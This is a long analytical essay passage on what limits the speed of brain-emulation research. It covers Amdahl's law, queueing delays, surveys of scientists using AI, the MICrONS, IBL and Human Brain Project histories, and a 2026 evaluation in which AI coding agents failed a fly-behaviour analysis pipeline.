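Suppose an emulation program takes 40 years: 16 for analysis, 12 for experiments and 12 for people to integrate the results. These figures are invented. For now, assume that each stage starts only after the previous one finishes.

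New software makes analysis 20 times faster, which cuts it from 16 years to 0.8 and the whole program from 40 years to 24.8. Amdahl's law gives the same answer. With p = 0.4 and s = 20, the overall speedup S is 1/(0.6 + 0.02), or about 1.6. If experiments also become three times faster, they take 4 years instead of 12, and the total falls to 16.8 years. Integration still takes 12 years, but its share of the program has risen from 30% to 71%. Halving the integration time brings the total down to 10.8 years.

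Halving integration time saves six years whether the program does it first or last. Those six years are 15% of the program's length if integration is halved first and 36% if it is halved last, because the rest of the program is shorter by then. Gwern's argument that replacing the person helps more as the software improves is therefore about the percentage of time saved. That percentage matters to a trading firm, which repeats the same decision all day, but a program that has to produce one emulation saves the same six years in either order.

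The faster tools in this example save 23 years without any change to integration. Other starting shares give different results with the same tools:

| Analysis (years) | Experiments (years) | Integration (years) | Total with faster tools | Years saved | Further years saved by halving integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 12 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 6 |
| 28 | 8 | 4 | 8.1 | 31.9 | 2 |
| 6 | 26 | 8 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 4 |
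| 8 | 8 | 24 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 12 |

If integration takes more than 20 of the 40 years, no improvement in the other stages can save 20 years. If it takes less, the possible saving depends on whether experiments can speed up. If experiments stay as slow as they are now because they are limited by tissue and animals, making analysis 20 times faster saves 20 years only if analysis takes more than 21 of the 40.

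Even a threefold gain in experiments may be optimistic. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated virtual laboratories, says only limited kinds of real experiment can be automated so far, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

Amdahl's law also treats the amount of work in each stage as fixed. Better physiology inference could replace some recordings, and progress in analysis would then shorten the experiments too. Faster tools can also create work for people, since more datasets mean more conflicts between datasets. If the extra results raised integration from 12 years to 20, the program with both kinds of faster tool would take 24.8 years instead of 16.8, which would cancel all the time the faster experiments had saved.

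### Steps that overlap

Adding up the stages' durations gives the total time only if each stage waits for the one before it to finish. Most large programs do some of their work in parallel, so the finish date depends on the longest chain of steps that each need the previous step's result. Project planners call this chain the critical path. Speeding up a step outside it does not bring the finish date forward.

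If analysis and experiments in the invented program run at the same time, with integration afterwards, the 40 years of work take 28 years, because the longest chain is 16 years of analysis followed by 12 of integration. Making analysis 20 times faster then saves only four years, compared with more than 15 without the overlap, because the team still has to wait 12 years for the experiments.

Overlap can also hide how much integration slows the program. If analysis instead comes first and people integrate results while the experiments are running, the program again takes 28 years. Halving integration time alone saves nothing because the experiments still take 12 years, and tripling the speed of experiments alone saves nothing because integration still takes 12. Doing both saves six years, so someone who tried one improvement at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was worth having.

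FlyWire's snapshots let modellers start work before proofreading was finished. Choosing the next experiment is harder to overlap with other work, because people need the last result to make the choice and must make it before the next experiment can start. If a program needs 30 such rounds and people spend four months on each decision, the decisions take ten years, however fast the tools are.

Those ten years might involve only a few people meeting now and then. Counting working hours would make integration look trivial, even though integration would set the finish date. A large amount of work can also finish sooner when many people share it. Hundreds of people shared FlyWire's proofreading and finished decades of work in a few years.

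### When results arrive faster than people can absorb them

Faster tools can make integration slower, because a team can integrate only so many results a month and the results arrive unevenly. In the simplest queue model, results arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a month. The team integrates one result at a time, takes a random amount of time on each, and would average μ a month if it were always busy.

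Let P(n) be the long-run chance that n results are in the queue, including the one the team is working on. The queue grows from n to n + 1 as often as it shrinks back again, so λP(n) = μP(n + 1). Each longer queue is therefore less likely than the one before by a factor of λ/μ, and the average number of results in the queue comes to λ/(μ − λ). Dividing by the arrival rate gives the average time from a result's arrival until the team has absorbed it:

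W = 1/(μ − λ) months.

If a team can add 10 results a month to the model, each result takes half a month on average to get there when 8 arrive per month, and two months when 9.5 arrive. A tool that increases output by 19% therefore makes each result take four times as long. At 10 or more arrivals per month, the average time never stabilizes. If 12 arrive each month, the backlog grows by about two a month and reaches about 24 after a year.

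Errors have a similar effect. Suppose 8 new results arrive each month, and one in ten of the results the team handles proves faulty and rejoins the queue. The team then handles about 8.9 results a month, and the average delay doubles from half a month to a month. Tools that their makers have already tested would help, because fewer results would come back.

When results arrive almost as fast as people can join them, small increases in capacity greatly shorten delays. If 9.5 results arrive a month, raising capacity from 10 to 11 a month reduces the average delay from two months to about 20 days. This is an argument for hiring or training one more person who understands several stages, and for giving an agent a small part of the work, such as converting files, while people do the rest.

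If the laboratory can continue other experiments during the delay, a two-month delay to each result may postpone the end of the program by only two months. But once the tools produce results faster than the team can absorb them, the team's capacity determines when the program ends. A program that needs people to absorb 1,200 results at 10 a month takes at least ten years, even if the tools produce all 1,200 in the first year.

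This model leaves out scientists' ability to discard weak results, deal first with those that other work depends on, or run the tools less often. Its exact delay estimates are therefore unreliable, but any team that works close to capacity with an uneven flow of results will have long waits.

### What scientists report

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, looks for such bottlenecks across science. It draws on 15 million anonymous conversations with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The survey asked about AI use, hours saved and obstacles to research.

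The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would leave 33 hours for the same work, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. The same speed-up throughout a 40-year program would save seven years. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours do not already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it saves a little over five.

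About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, adds that about a fifth of the saved time went into experiments and data collection, so scientists are already moving some effort to the stages that AI has sped up least.

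These answers are the scientists' own estimates, and people are often poor judges of how long a task would have taken without a tool. Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have brought in too many frequent AI users. The survey also covered many fields, so it combines biologists' answers with those of people who can test an idea on a computer. A growing list of waiting hypotheses delays important work only if some of them are good. In an interview for Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu said that the team had not examined the hypotheses' quality, though he suspected that many were worth considering.

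The greater difficulty for brain emulation is that the survey's figures cover the backlog of ideas waiting to be tested, not the backlog of results waiting to be added to a model. After the giant fibre's signal failed in the model by Minnick and colleagues, the idea that electrical synapses carry it would have to wait until a laboratory could measure them. The measurement would then have to wait until a modeller decided how to add it to a map of chemical synapses. A long wait for the laboratory may keep the second wait short, because finished results reach the modellers slowly.

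A laboratory with 100 plausible hypotheses and room to test ten has to choose among them, and that choice is part of integration. Codreanu told Gamble that AI could help by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. People would still have to weigh an easy, minor test against an expensive one that might settle a large question. About half of the surveyed scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects. In brain emulation, that could mean more analysis of existing connectomes and fewer of the difficult recordings that the field lacks.

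Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, come closer to measuring the human part of joint work. They analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics using ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, for example to have it clarified, checked or revised. For the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more expertise. This fits the view that human attention goes mainly to judgements that need specialist knowledge. But a follow-up can take ten seconds or a week, so the one-third figure cannot be used as a share of time in Amdahl's law.

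Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists mainly used language models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions, classification and generating data. A faster language model would therefore speed up much of the work around a tracing network but would not replace the network.

### Weak links in automated research

Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back total output because more of something else cannot easily replace them. They often describe output Y with a formula of this kind:

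Y = (a₁x₁^(−r) + a₂x₂^(−r) + …)^(−1/r).

Each x is how much of a task gets done compared with today, each a is that task's present share, and the shares add up to 1. The number r measures how poorly tasks substitute for one another, and is above zero when there are weak links. When r is 1, the formula is Amdahl's law, and output rises by a factor of 1.67 if analysis has a 40% share and becomes infinitely fast. The factor is 1.29 when r is 2 and 2.78 when r is 0.5. The value of r would be low for a research program that could infer physiology from wiring, because analysis could stand in for experiments, and high for one that needed a new recording for every parameter.

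*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies a weak-link model to the American economy. Software is about 2% of the economy, and unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. The paper's preliminary estimates show machines' productivity at a given task growing at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. At that rate, a machine's productivity relative to a person's grows by a factor of about 1.8 in 20 years. If people keep doing the integration while machines take over other work, the productivity gap between the two kinds of work keeps widening.

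In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers can invert matrices extremely fast but people must still decide "what hypothesis to test". He concludes that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

Critics mostly dispute how long the weak links will last. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, output is only 4% higher by 2040, according to Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts annual growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner. Past data cannot settle this because they come from a period when machines could not do most scientific work. If an AI system could integrate results as well as a specialist,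 integration would no longer be a weak link.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) models research directly, using about 207,000 research sessions with its own AI models. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), present capabilities could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step could raise it 15- or 16-fold. Anthropic presents these as scenarios, not forecasts.

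Under Amdahl's law, a 16-fold speedup means that about 6% of the original work remains. If people also had to do another tenth of the original work, such as settling conflicts and choosing experiments, the speedup would fall to about sixfold. Neuroscience involves more physical work than statistics, so the limit on its speedup would be lower. PyTorchKR puts data gathering at 28.6% of research time across the sciences. If data gathering got no faster and everything else became instant, research would be 3.5 times as fast.

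A Chinese news report, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), says that AI at its full present capability could take over 27% to 52% of researchers' hours, with a median of 38%. If those hours took no time and all lay on the longest chain of dependent tasks, a 40-year program would shrink to about 25 years at the median and 19 at the top of the range. The saving would be smaller if some of the hours lay outside that chain, and time spent checking the AI's work would reduce it further.

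A field can also increase its capacity to integrate results while people still do the work. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in another paper called *AI in Science*, distinguish ordinary scientists from those expert in using AI. In their model, better AI raises productivity more when a larger share of scientists are experts, so they stress training and the design of organisations. They consider human judgement indispensable for weighing trade-offs and interpreting context, particularly where data are sparse, as they are in most of brain emulation. Because the field is so small, training even a few dozen specialists to work across several stages could noticeably increase the number of results it can integrate.

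## What large neuroscience projects show about human coordination

The 40-year program in the previous section used invented figures for the time people spend on integration. Finished projects could supply real figures if their histories showed how long integration took. Three large projects organised integration very differently. MICrONS passed one block of mouse brain from one laboratory to the next, the International Brain Laboratory had a dozen laboratories run the same experiment, and the Human Brain Project tried to combine a whole field's data.

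### MICrONS: one block of tissue, three main sites

More than 150 researchers from 22 institutions worked on MICrONS, according to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* (2025). Three institutions did most of the work. Baylor College of Medicine recorded the mouse's brain activity, the Allen Institute cut and photographed the tissue, and Princeton aligned the images and traced the neurons.

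How long MICrONS took depends on the start date used. The call for proposals, *New funding opportunity*, set out three phases over five years. IARPA's *MICrONS* page dates the meeting for applicants to July 2014 and the deadline for proposals to March 2015. The Allen Institute (2016) announced its $18.7 million contract a year after the deadline. The teams released their first public data in July 2021, and Tompa (2021), in *Brain scientists unveil wiring diagram containing 200,000 cells*, counted five years. When the main papers appeared in April 2025, Princeton counted nine years, the Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* (2025) seven, and the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* about ten.

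The 2021 release is the fairest end point because outside scientists could use the data from then on. The 20 months between the applicants' meeting and the contract were also a human delay, but they had nothing to do with integration, so an agent that settled conflicting labels and chose stains would not have shortened them.

The laboratory work was quick by comparison. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) gives the dates. Baylor recorded from the mouse over about a week in March 2018, and the animal died on 16 March. Staff watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, and five automated microscopes then ran for about six months. Cutting and imaging took less than seven of the 40 months between the mouse's death and the first data release. The other 33 or so months were spent on staining, alignment,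 tracing, proofreading, writing software and any waiting between groups.

The team protected itself against a late failure by preparing more animals than it needed. It operated on 31 mice, kept eight, and chose one for cutting. The criteria included the surgery at the start and the quality of the stained tissue at the end, so the choice depended on results from more than one site.

Cutting still went wrong in places. In 2016 Christof Koch, then president of the Allen Institute, warned that losing two slices in a row would force the team to start over. The machine did lose consecutive slices early in the run, but the team continued, using only the later 71% of the block. A pause to trim the block and change the knife then split that part in two. Princeton traced the two pieces separately, and proofreaders have worked only in the larger one, so problems during cutting limited which neurons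 a modeller could rely on years later.

### Matching recorded cells to traced cells

Baylor's recordings and Princeton's tracings covered the same tissue but did not line up. The recordings show each neuron as a flickering spot under a light microscope, while the tracings show its detailed shape in tissue that shrank and bent during preparation. Researchers have to match the spots to the shapes before they can test whether connected neurons respond to the same images.

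Experts first marked 2,934 landmarks visible in both sets of images, mainly cell bodies and forks in blood vessels. Software then fitted a chain of transformations to map any point in one set to the other. A simple stretch, rotation and bend left an average error of about 10 micrometres. The remaining errors followed a pattern along the direction of cutting, at roughly the spacing of knife cleanings and tape changes. To interpret this pattern, the people aligning the images had to know how their colleagues had cut the tissue. The team then divided the block into five layers, and later 21, and corrected each layer separately, which reduced the error to 4.6 micrometres.

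Finer corrections followed, the last of which bends the images until every landmark fits almost perfectly. A good fit at the landmarks is therefore weak evidence that the alignment is accurate, so the team left out one landmark at a time and checked how well the others predicted its position. Bae and colleagues report an average error of 3.8 micrometres, which is less than the width of a cell body but can still lead to a match with the wrong neighbouring cell in crowded tissue.

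Experts compared the images side by side and matched 19,181 recorded units to 15,439 traced neurons by hand. There are more units than neurons because Baylor recorded some neurons in several sessions. As a check, the team looked at neurons that experts had matched independently in two sessions. These neurons' responses in the two sessions were more similar to each other than to those of the nearest other cell.

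Software extended the matching to the remaining units. If d(i, j) is the distance between recorded unit i and traced neuron j, and m(i) is the neuron that the software assigns to unit i, it looks for the assignment with the smallest total distance

Σ d(i, m(i)),

using each neuron at most once in a round of matching. Suppose unit A lies 2 micrometres from neuron 1 and 3 from neuron 2, while unit B lies 1 from neuron 1 and 9 from neuron 2. Neuron 1 is the closest to both units. The software gives it to B and gives neuron 2 to A, for a total of 4 micrometres instead of 11.

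The automatic matches agreed with the experts' 83% of the time. A second method aligned the two sets of images using only their blood vessels, with no hand-placed landmarks, and its matches agreed with the experts' 84% of the time. Where the two methods gave the same answer, agreement with the experts rose to 89%, and the combined list still covered 29,620 neurons.

Accuracy is lower for connections than for individual neurons, because both neurons in a pair have to be right. If errors are independent, 83% accuracy per neuron means that only 69% of pairs are correct, and 89% accuracy means that 79% are.

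The Allen Institute and Baylor shared the job. MICrONS Explorer's *Release Notes v117, July 2021* (2021) credit Allen Institute staff with the landmarks and the transformation. A Baylor scientist devised the procedure for matching cells, and trained staff carried it out. A later project could now skip the landmarks by using the blood-vessel method, so a narrow tool can do part of this integration. The team could measure the tool's accuracy only because experts had already matched thousands of cells by hand. Scientists still have to decide how many wrong pairs a study can tolerate.

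### Managers and proofreaders

Much of the other coordination in MICrONS was ordinary management. IARPA funded and coordinated the program, and the Allen Institute had its own program management team. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the system the teams used to share data, according to the acknowledgements on MICrONS Explorer.

Bae and colleagues report that proofreading and analysis took the most working hours. By September 2024 the map included 1,046,656 edits. A full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 edits a week when extending axons, so the edits would take 35 to 52 person-years at that speed. The true figure is probably lower, because extending axons is the slowest kind of proofreading and software made more than 164,000 of the edits.

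Poor coordination can also affect the data instead of the schedule. Each group chose neurons to proofread for its own studies, and proofreaders followed axons under five different rules. Some traced every branch to its end, while others stopped once an axon had 100 synapses. A modeller who wants evenly checked wiring must first sort the neurons by the rule used to proofread them. FlyWire largely avoided this problem by proofreading in a fixed order. The US National Institutes of Health now funds a scheme that lets outside researchers request proofreading, so people still choose which parts to improve.

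A second project of this kind should be faster. The MICrONS team had to invent many of its tools, and FlyWire then used some of them. Thomas Macrina, who worked on MICrONS as a graduate student, has since founded a company, Zetta AI, that aligns, traces and proofreads images for other groups. MICrONS took longer partly because it was first, so forecasts should not add that extra time to every later brain.

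### The International Brain Laboratory: agreeing before recording

The International Brain Laboratory (IBL) set out its plan in December 2017 in *An International Laboratory for Systems and Computational Neuroscience*. Its members wanted a theory of how the whole brain, down to single neurons, produces one complex behaviour. No one laboratory could record from enough of the brain, so they agreed to share a task, equipment, data and analyses.

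In the task, a mouse sees a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and reports which side it is on. The experimenters vary how faint the pattern is and how often it appears on each side. A mouse that has noticed the pattern appearing more often on the left can guess left when the stripes are hard to see.

Mice may behave differently in different laboratories. *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, the IBL's 2021 paper on the task, cites earlier work in which even the sex of the experimenter affected the results of simple tests of pain or stress. Inbred mice also vary in behaviour as much as outbred ones, so using genetically similar animals does not solve the problem. The IBL standardised its training, software and hardware. Its mice learned at different speeds, but once trained they performed similarly in every laboratory.

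That paper appeared almost three and a half years after the founding one. The IBL spent some of that time building equipment and training animals rather than reaching agreement. But it did much of its integration before the main recordings, whereas MICrONS had to match cells afterwards.

Recordings proved harder to standardise than behaviour. In *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (Banga, Benson and colleagues, 2025), several laboratories aimed the same type of probe at the same place in the brain, but some results still varied considerably between them. This was partly because the probes sometimes missed the intended spot and partly because some common statistical tests were too weak to give stable answers. Shared rules for rejecting poor recordings helped. According to *Open Data In Neurophysiology*, a review of such projects, different analyses of the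 same IBL data can also change an experiment's result, so people who agree on how to collect data still have to agree on how to interpret it.

The finished map came out in September 2025, in Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues' *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*. Twelve laboratories contributed recordings from 139 mice. *BrainWideBench* (2026), which uses the data to test models of neural activity, reports 688 probe insertions across 276 regions, or about five insertions per mouse. Each mouse supplied only a small part of the map, and combining the recordings makes sense only because every mouse did the same task.

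The shared protocol has also made the data easier for outsiders to use. *Inpainting the Neural Picture* used data from 20 of the mice, each with recordings from three to seven of eight selected brain areas. It hid one recorded area per mouse and trained a model to predict that area's activity from the others. Brain emulation needs this kind of tool because complete recordings are out of reach, and it would be much harder to build from 20 unrelated experiments.

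### The Human Brain Project and Blue Brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to build detailed simulations of brain tissue. Its best-known result, published in 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons in a small piece of rat cortex. The team had measured only a little of the wiring and used general rules to fill in the rest. A central group integrated the data and could decide for itself how to combine sparse and conflicting measurements.

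The Human Brain Project began in 2013 with the same ambition on a European scale, and Markram was one of its leaders. It aimed to combine existing neuroscience knowledge in a simulation of the human brain. *The arisal of data spaces*, a survey of research data projects, reports an investment of €607 million over ten years and more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions in 19 countries.

In July 2014, after the leaders of the Human Brain Project left cognitive neuroscience out of the core plan for its next phase, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter to the European Commission. They objected to the project's narrow scientific approach and to how its leaders made decisions, and called for an independent review. A mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, who headed the Jülich research centre in Germany, agreed with much of the criticism in its March 2015 report. It recommended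 bringing cognitive neuroscience back and reforming the governance, because the same people were helping to make decisions, carry them out and supervise them. It also wanted the project to set more realistic expectations about simulating the brain.

Coordination failed here because the scientists disagreed about which questions the project should study and who should decide. Faster integration would not have prevented that. If the leaders had let an AI agent decide, the critics could have made the same complaint about the agent's instructions.

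The project was also slow to connect the platforms it built. In 2016 partner institutions released six separate platforms for jobs such as simulating brains, managing medical data and controlling virtual robots. Nobody had designed them as one system from the beginning. *Human Brain Project Partnering Projects Meeting* describes an "urgent need to create links between the platforms", which led to a joint platform in 2018, five years after the project started. A permanent service called EBRAINS followed in 2019.

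Most accounts of the project's achievements come from its members and sympathisers. *The arisal of data spaces* counts more than 160 digital tools. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, a favourable review, highlights a detailed atlas of the human brain, the EBRAINS platform, and SpiNNaker, a computer built to run networks of spiking neurons. In *The coming decade of digital brain research*, project members list findings on learning, vision, sleep and consciousness, and say the project's aim in 2013 was a deeper understanding of the brain. The project did not produce a working simulation of a whole human brain. Even with perfect management it could not have done so, because the necessary recordings and biological knowledge were missing, as they still are.

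### Evidence from larger samples of teams

Three famous projects are a small sample, but research on ordinary teams gives some idea of whether their troubles are typical. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects that involved more universities did less to coordinate their work, through activities such as dividing up responsibilities and passing on knowledge. They also achieved less, as measured by outcomes that included new knowledge, new tools and trained students.

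A mediation analysis tests whether the first of these results can explain the second. Let U be the number of universities, C the amount of coordination and Y the outcomes. In the standard linear version, a is the change in C for each extra university, and b is the change in Y for each extra unit of C when U stays the same. The total effect of an extra university on outcomes is then

c = c′ + ab,

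where ab is the part that works through coordination and c′ is everything else. With invented numbers, suppose each extra university lowers the coordination score by 2 points and each point is worth 0.5 of an outcome. Then ab is −1. If projects lose one outcome for each extra university in total, c′ is zero and coordination accounts for the whole loss. Cummings and Kiesler found that insufficient coordination did explain the poorer results of projects with more universities.

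The finding supports the view that better coordination would help brain emulation, but it does not prove that weak coordination caused the poor results. A project failing for scientific reasons may also stop holding meetings. The researchers counted outcomes, so their results cannot show how many months a project lost.

Distance seems to matter more than the mixture of disciplines. *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2003), an earlier study of 62 projects, found that involving more universities caused more trouble than involving more disciplines. Bringing researchers together in person helped somewhat. This is encouraging for brain emulation, which needs chemists, microscopists and modellers, because a program could put them in one building. But the study is more than 20 years old, and researchers can now edit the same connectome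 from different continents.

Scientists may also need to work in teams more as knowledge accumulates. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones behind the weak-link models) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008) that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute anything new. People respond by studying longer or specialising, and specialists need colleagues. His example is the microprocessor, whose first designers worked out the architecture but needed Federico Faggin to turn it into a working chip.

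Jones's evidence comes from 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in all 36 technical fields. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade, and those who worked alone became less likely to switch fields. To measure how much earlier knowledge an invention relied on, he counted the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Teams were larger and inventors more specialised where that count was high.

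The figures on age are less reliable than those on teams, because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those inventors were not a random sample. Patents are also only a rough guide to neuroscience. But if the pattern holds in neuroscience, people who understand several stages of brain emulation will become scarcer as each stage advances, even though programs will need them more.

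Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that hiring, the obvious remedy for a late software project, makes it later. Experienced staff have to spend time training the newcomers. Each new person also adds lines of communication, which grow with the number of pairs, as file converters do.

Whether the warning holds depends on how much work is left. Suppose a team of six adds four people, who contribute nothing for two months while each takes up half of one colleague's time. The team's output falls from six person-months a month to four, then rises to ten. If 12 person-months of work remain, the original team would finish in 2 months and the enlarged team in 2.4. If 30 remain, the original team would finish in 5 months and the enlarged team in 4.2. Adding the four people saves time only if more than 18 person-months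 remain, which is three months of work for the original team.

A brain emulation program expected to run for decades is far beyond that point, even if training takes years instead of months. Brooks's argument is also weaker for work that people can divide with little discussion, such as proofreading. It applies best to a small group trying to settle many connected decisions before a deadline, which is also when the people running a program would be most tempted to bring in an AI agent.

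### How much of the delay was coordination

| | MICrONS | International Brain Laboratory | Human Brain Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 150 researchers, 22 institutions | 22 laboratories, 12 of them supplying recordings for the map | More than 500 researchers, 155 institutions |
| Start to usable result | About 5 years from contract to public data | About 3.5 years from plan to the paper on the task, nearly 8 to the map's publication | 3 years to separate platforms, 5 to a joint one |
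| Who did the integrating | Program managers, data engineers and cell matchers | The laboratories, mostly by agreeing on a protocol beforehand | Blue Brain and the platform teams, later a joint platform |
| Likely sources of delay | Contracting, new tools, proofreading | Standardising equipment, training mice, controlling recording quality | Disputes over aims and control, platforms built separately |
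| Share of time due to coordination | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

None of these sources separates the time lost to coordination from the time taken by funding, equipment and research. The MICrONS dates give only a very loose upper limit. If cutting and imaging took seven of the 40 months after the mouse died, coordination could have caused at most about four fifths of the delay. The true share is probably well below that, because the same months also had to cover staining, new software and extensive proofreading.

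The choice of cases also biases the comparison. These projects are famous because they were large, successful or controversial, whereas a collaboration that broke up over a failed hand-off leaves no timeline to study. The same bias exists within MICrONS. IARPA recruited three teams for the $100 million program, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*, but the cubic-millimetre map of 2025 came from the group that joined Baylor, the Allen Institute and Princeton, so its schedule is not an average for the program. Cummings and Kiesler's larger sample reduces this problem but does not measure time.

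Most of the work also predates capable AI agents. The teams wrote alignment software, data converters and matching programs by hand, and some of that programming would take much less time now. Human-led integration may therefore not need to take as long as it did in these projects, since a scientist can use an agent for narrow programming tasks and still choose the stain or the protocol.

A future project could measure how much delay comes from poor hand-offs by recording when each result was ready, when the next group had staff free to use it, and when that group began. Time spent waiting for staff would suggest a shortage of people or money, and any delay after that would suggest a poor hand-off. The proofreading system behind MICrONS already keeps a history of edits, so part of this record would take almost no extra work to collect.

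## Whether AI agents can run a whole research pipeline

If poor hand-offs between groups cause much of the delay, giving every stage to one AI agent might remove it. In June 2026, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues tested this in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, using an analysis that fly laboratories already do. The agents had to work out from video whether using light to change the activity of chosen neurons alters how a fly walks. Researchers who want to compare an emulated fly with a real one will need measurements of this kind, although the analysis is not itself brain emulation.

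### Seven stages of fly analysis

The pipeline starts by tracking each fly's body through the video. Registration converts the tracks from pixels to millimetres, and another program finds 21 points on each fly's body, such as the tips of its legs. Further stages compute features such as speed, mark the frames in which a fly is walking, and divide each leg's movement into swing (in the air) and stance (on the ground). The last stage runs statistical tests on ten genetic lines of flies to find which keep their legs on the ground for more or less time when the light is on. Building one stage takes an expert from a few hours to several months.

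The team, from Cornell University and Janelia, tested four agents. They ran two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, each in its own company's coding program (Claude Code or Codex) and in a separate one called Terminus-2. Each agent attempted every stage three times, usually with three videos to work from, and the team then ran the agent's finished code on all 44 videos.

For most stages, a solution passed if at least 95% of the test cases met a standard based on an expert's solution. For example, the walking classifier had to reach 95% of the expert's accuracy, and errors in the body points could be at most 1.5 times the expert's. A solution to the final stage passed only if its statistical results were right for all ten lines.

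The agents passed 48 of 84 attempts at single stages. The team then asked Claude Code and Codex to do the whole analysis. The last column of the table covers the six runs with full instructions for every stage.

| Stage | Passes alone, four agents (of 12) | Passes alone, Claude Code and Codex (of 6) | Passes in the whole pipeline, Claude Code and Codex (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
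| Registration | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Body points | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Movement features | 10 | 6 | 1, with correct body tracks supplied |
| Walking classification | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Swing and stance | 2 | 0 | 0, with correct body tracks supplied |
| Statistical comparison | 8 | 4 | 0 |

These results do not depend much on where the team set the pass marks. Doubling the permitted error left 92% of the verdicts unchanged.

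Building the tests also exposed mistakes in the experts' work. When agents kept failing registration on certain videos, the team discovered that its own reference answer had flipped coordinates for those videos. The team also found errors in feature definitions that several rounds of peer review had missed. As with FlyWire's mirrored images, the files were readable, but there was a mistake in what the data represented.

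### Why the whole pipeline failed

In six further runs, the agents received only the data and the scientific goal. None of the 12 full-pipeline runs produced a correct final result. Between them, the agents found one of 48 real effects, so most of their partial credit came from lines where the right answer was "no effect".

Some failures would be likely even if the agents did as well at each stage in the pipeline as when it was tested alone. Excluding the two stages that Claude Code and Codex never passed, the chance of passing the other five would be 5/6 × 6/6 × 6/6 × 5/6 × 4/6, or about 46%. But on registration, body points and walking classification, the agents fell from 16 passes in 18 attempts when each stage was tested alone to five in 18 inside the pipeline, even though the team tested all three on inputs that did not depend on the agents' earlier work.

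To find out where the final result went wrong, Horstmann and colleagues replaced some of the agents' intermediate results with correct ones and reran the agents' own code for the later stages. Claude Code's runs had originally got an average of 4.7 of the ten fly lines right. Correct body tracks raised this only to 5.3, but correct inputs from all the earlier stages raised it to 9.3. Codex's average rose from 3.0 to 3.3 with correct body tracks and to 8.3 with all the inputs correct. With all the inputs correct, three of the six runs passed.

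The agents did worst at body tracking, but fixing that stage alone barely improved the results because later stages had also failed. Given correct inputs, Codex's last stage did at least as well as when that stage was its only task, so earlier errors explain its loss in the full pipeline. Claude Code's last stage, also given correct inputs, scored slightly below the perfect score it had earned when that stage was its only task, so the version it wrote for the full pipeline was also weaker.

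The agents also put less work into each stage when they ran the whole pipeline. They trained some networks for less time and skipped steps that they had included in every attempt at a stage on its own. Nearly half of the trained models they submitted for body points and walking did not follow the required format, so the team could not run them. Codex spent about an hour on the whole pipeline, compared with 2.4 hours on the seven stages separately. Claude Code spent five hours, compared with about eight, but some of that saving came from running tasks in parallel.

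A person using these models would have got better results by assigning seven bounded tasks than one large one. Body tracking would still have failed, but a real laboratory would give the agent the tracker its researchers already trust instead of asking it to write one from scratch.

### Pictures and scores

Scientists usually check a tracking program by drawing its output over the video and looking for mistakes. Claude Code and Codex did this too, but they often misread the images. Horstmann and colleagues sorted these visual checks by outcome and found that, in every task where the agents looked at images, more checks failed to lead to a needed correction than improved the code.

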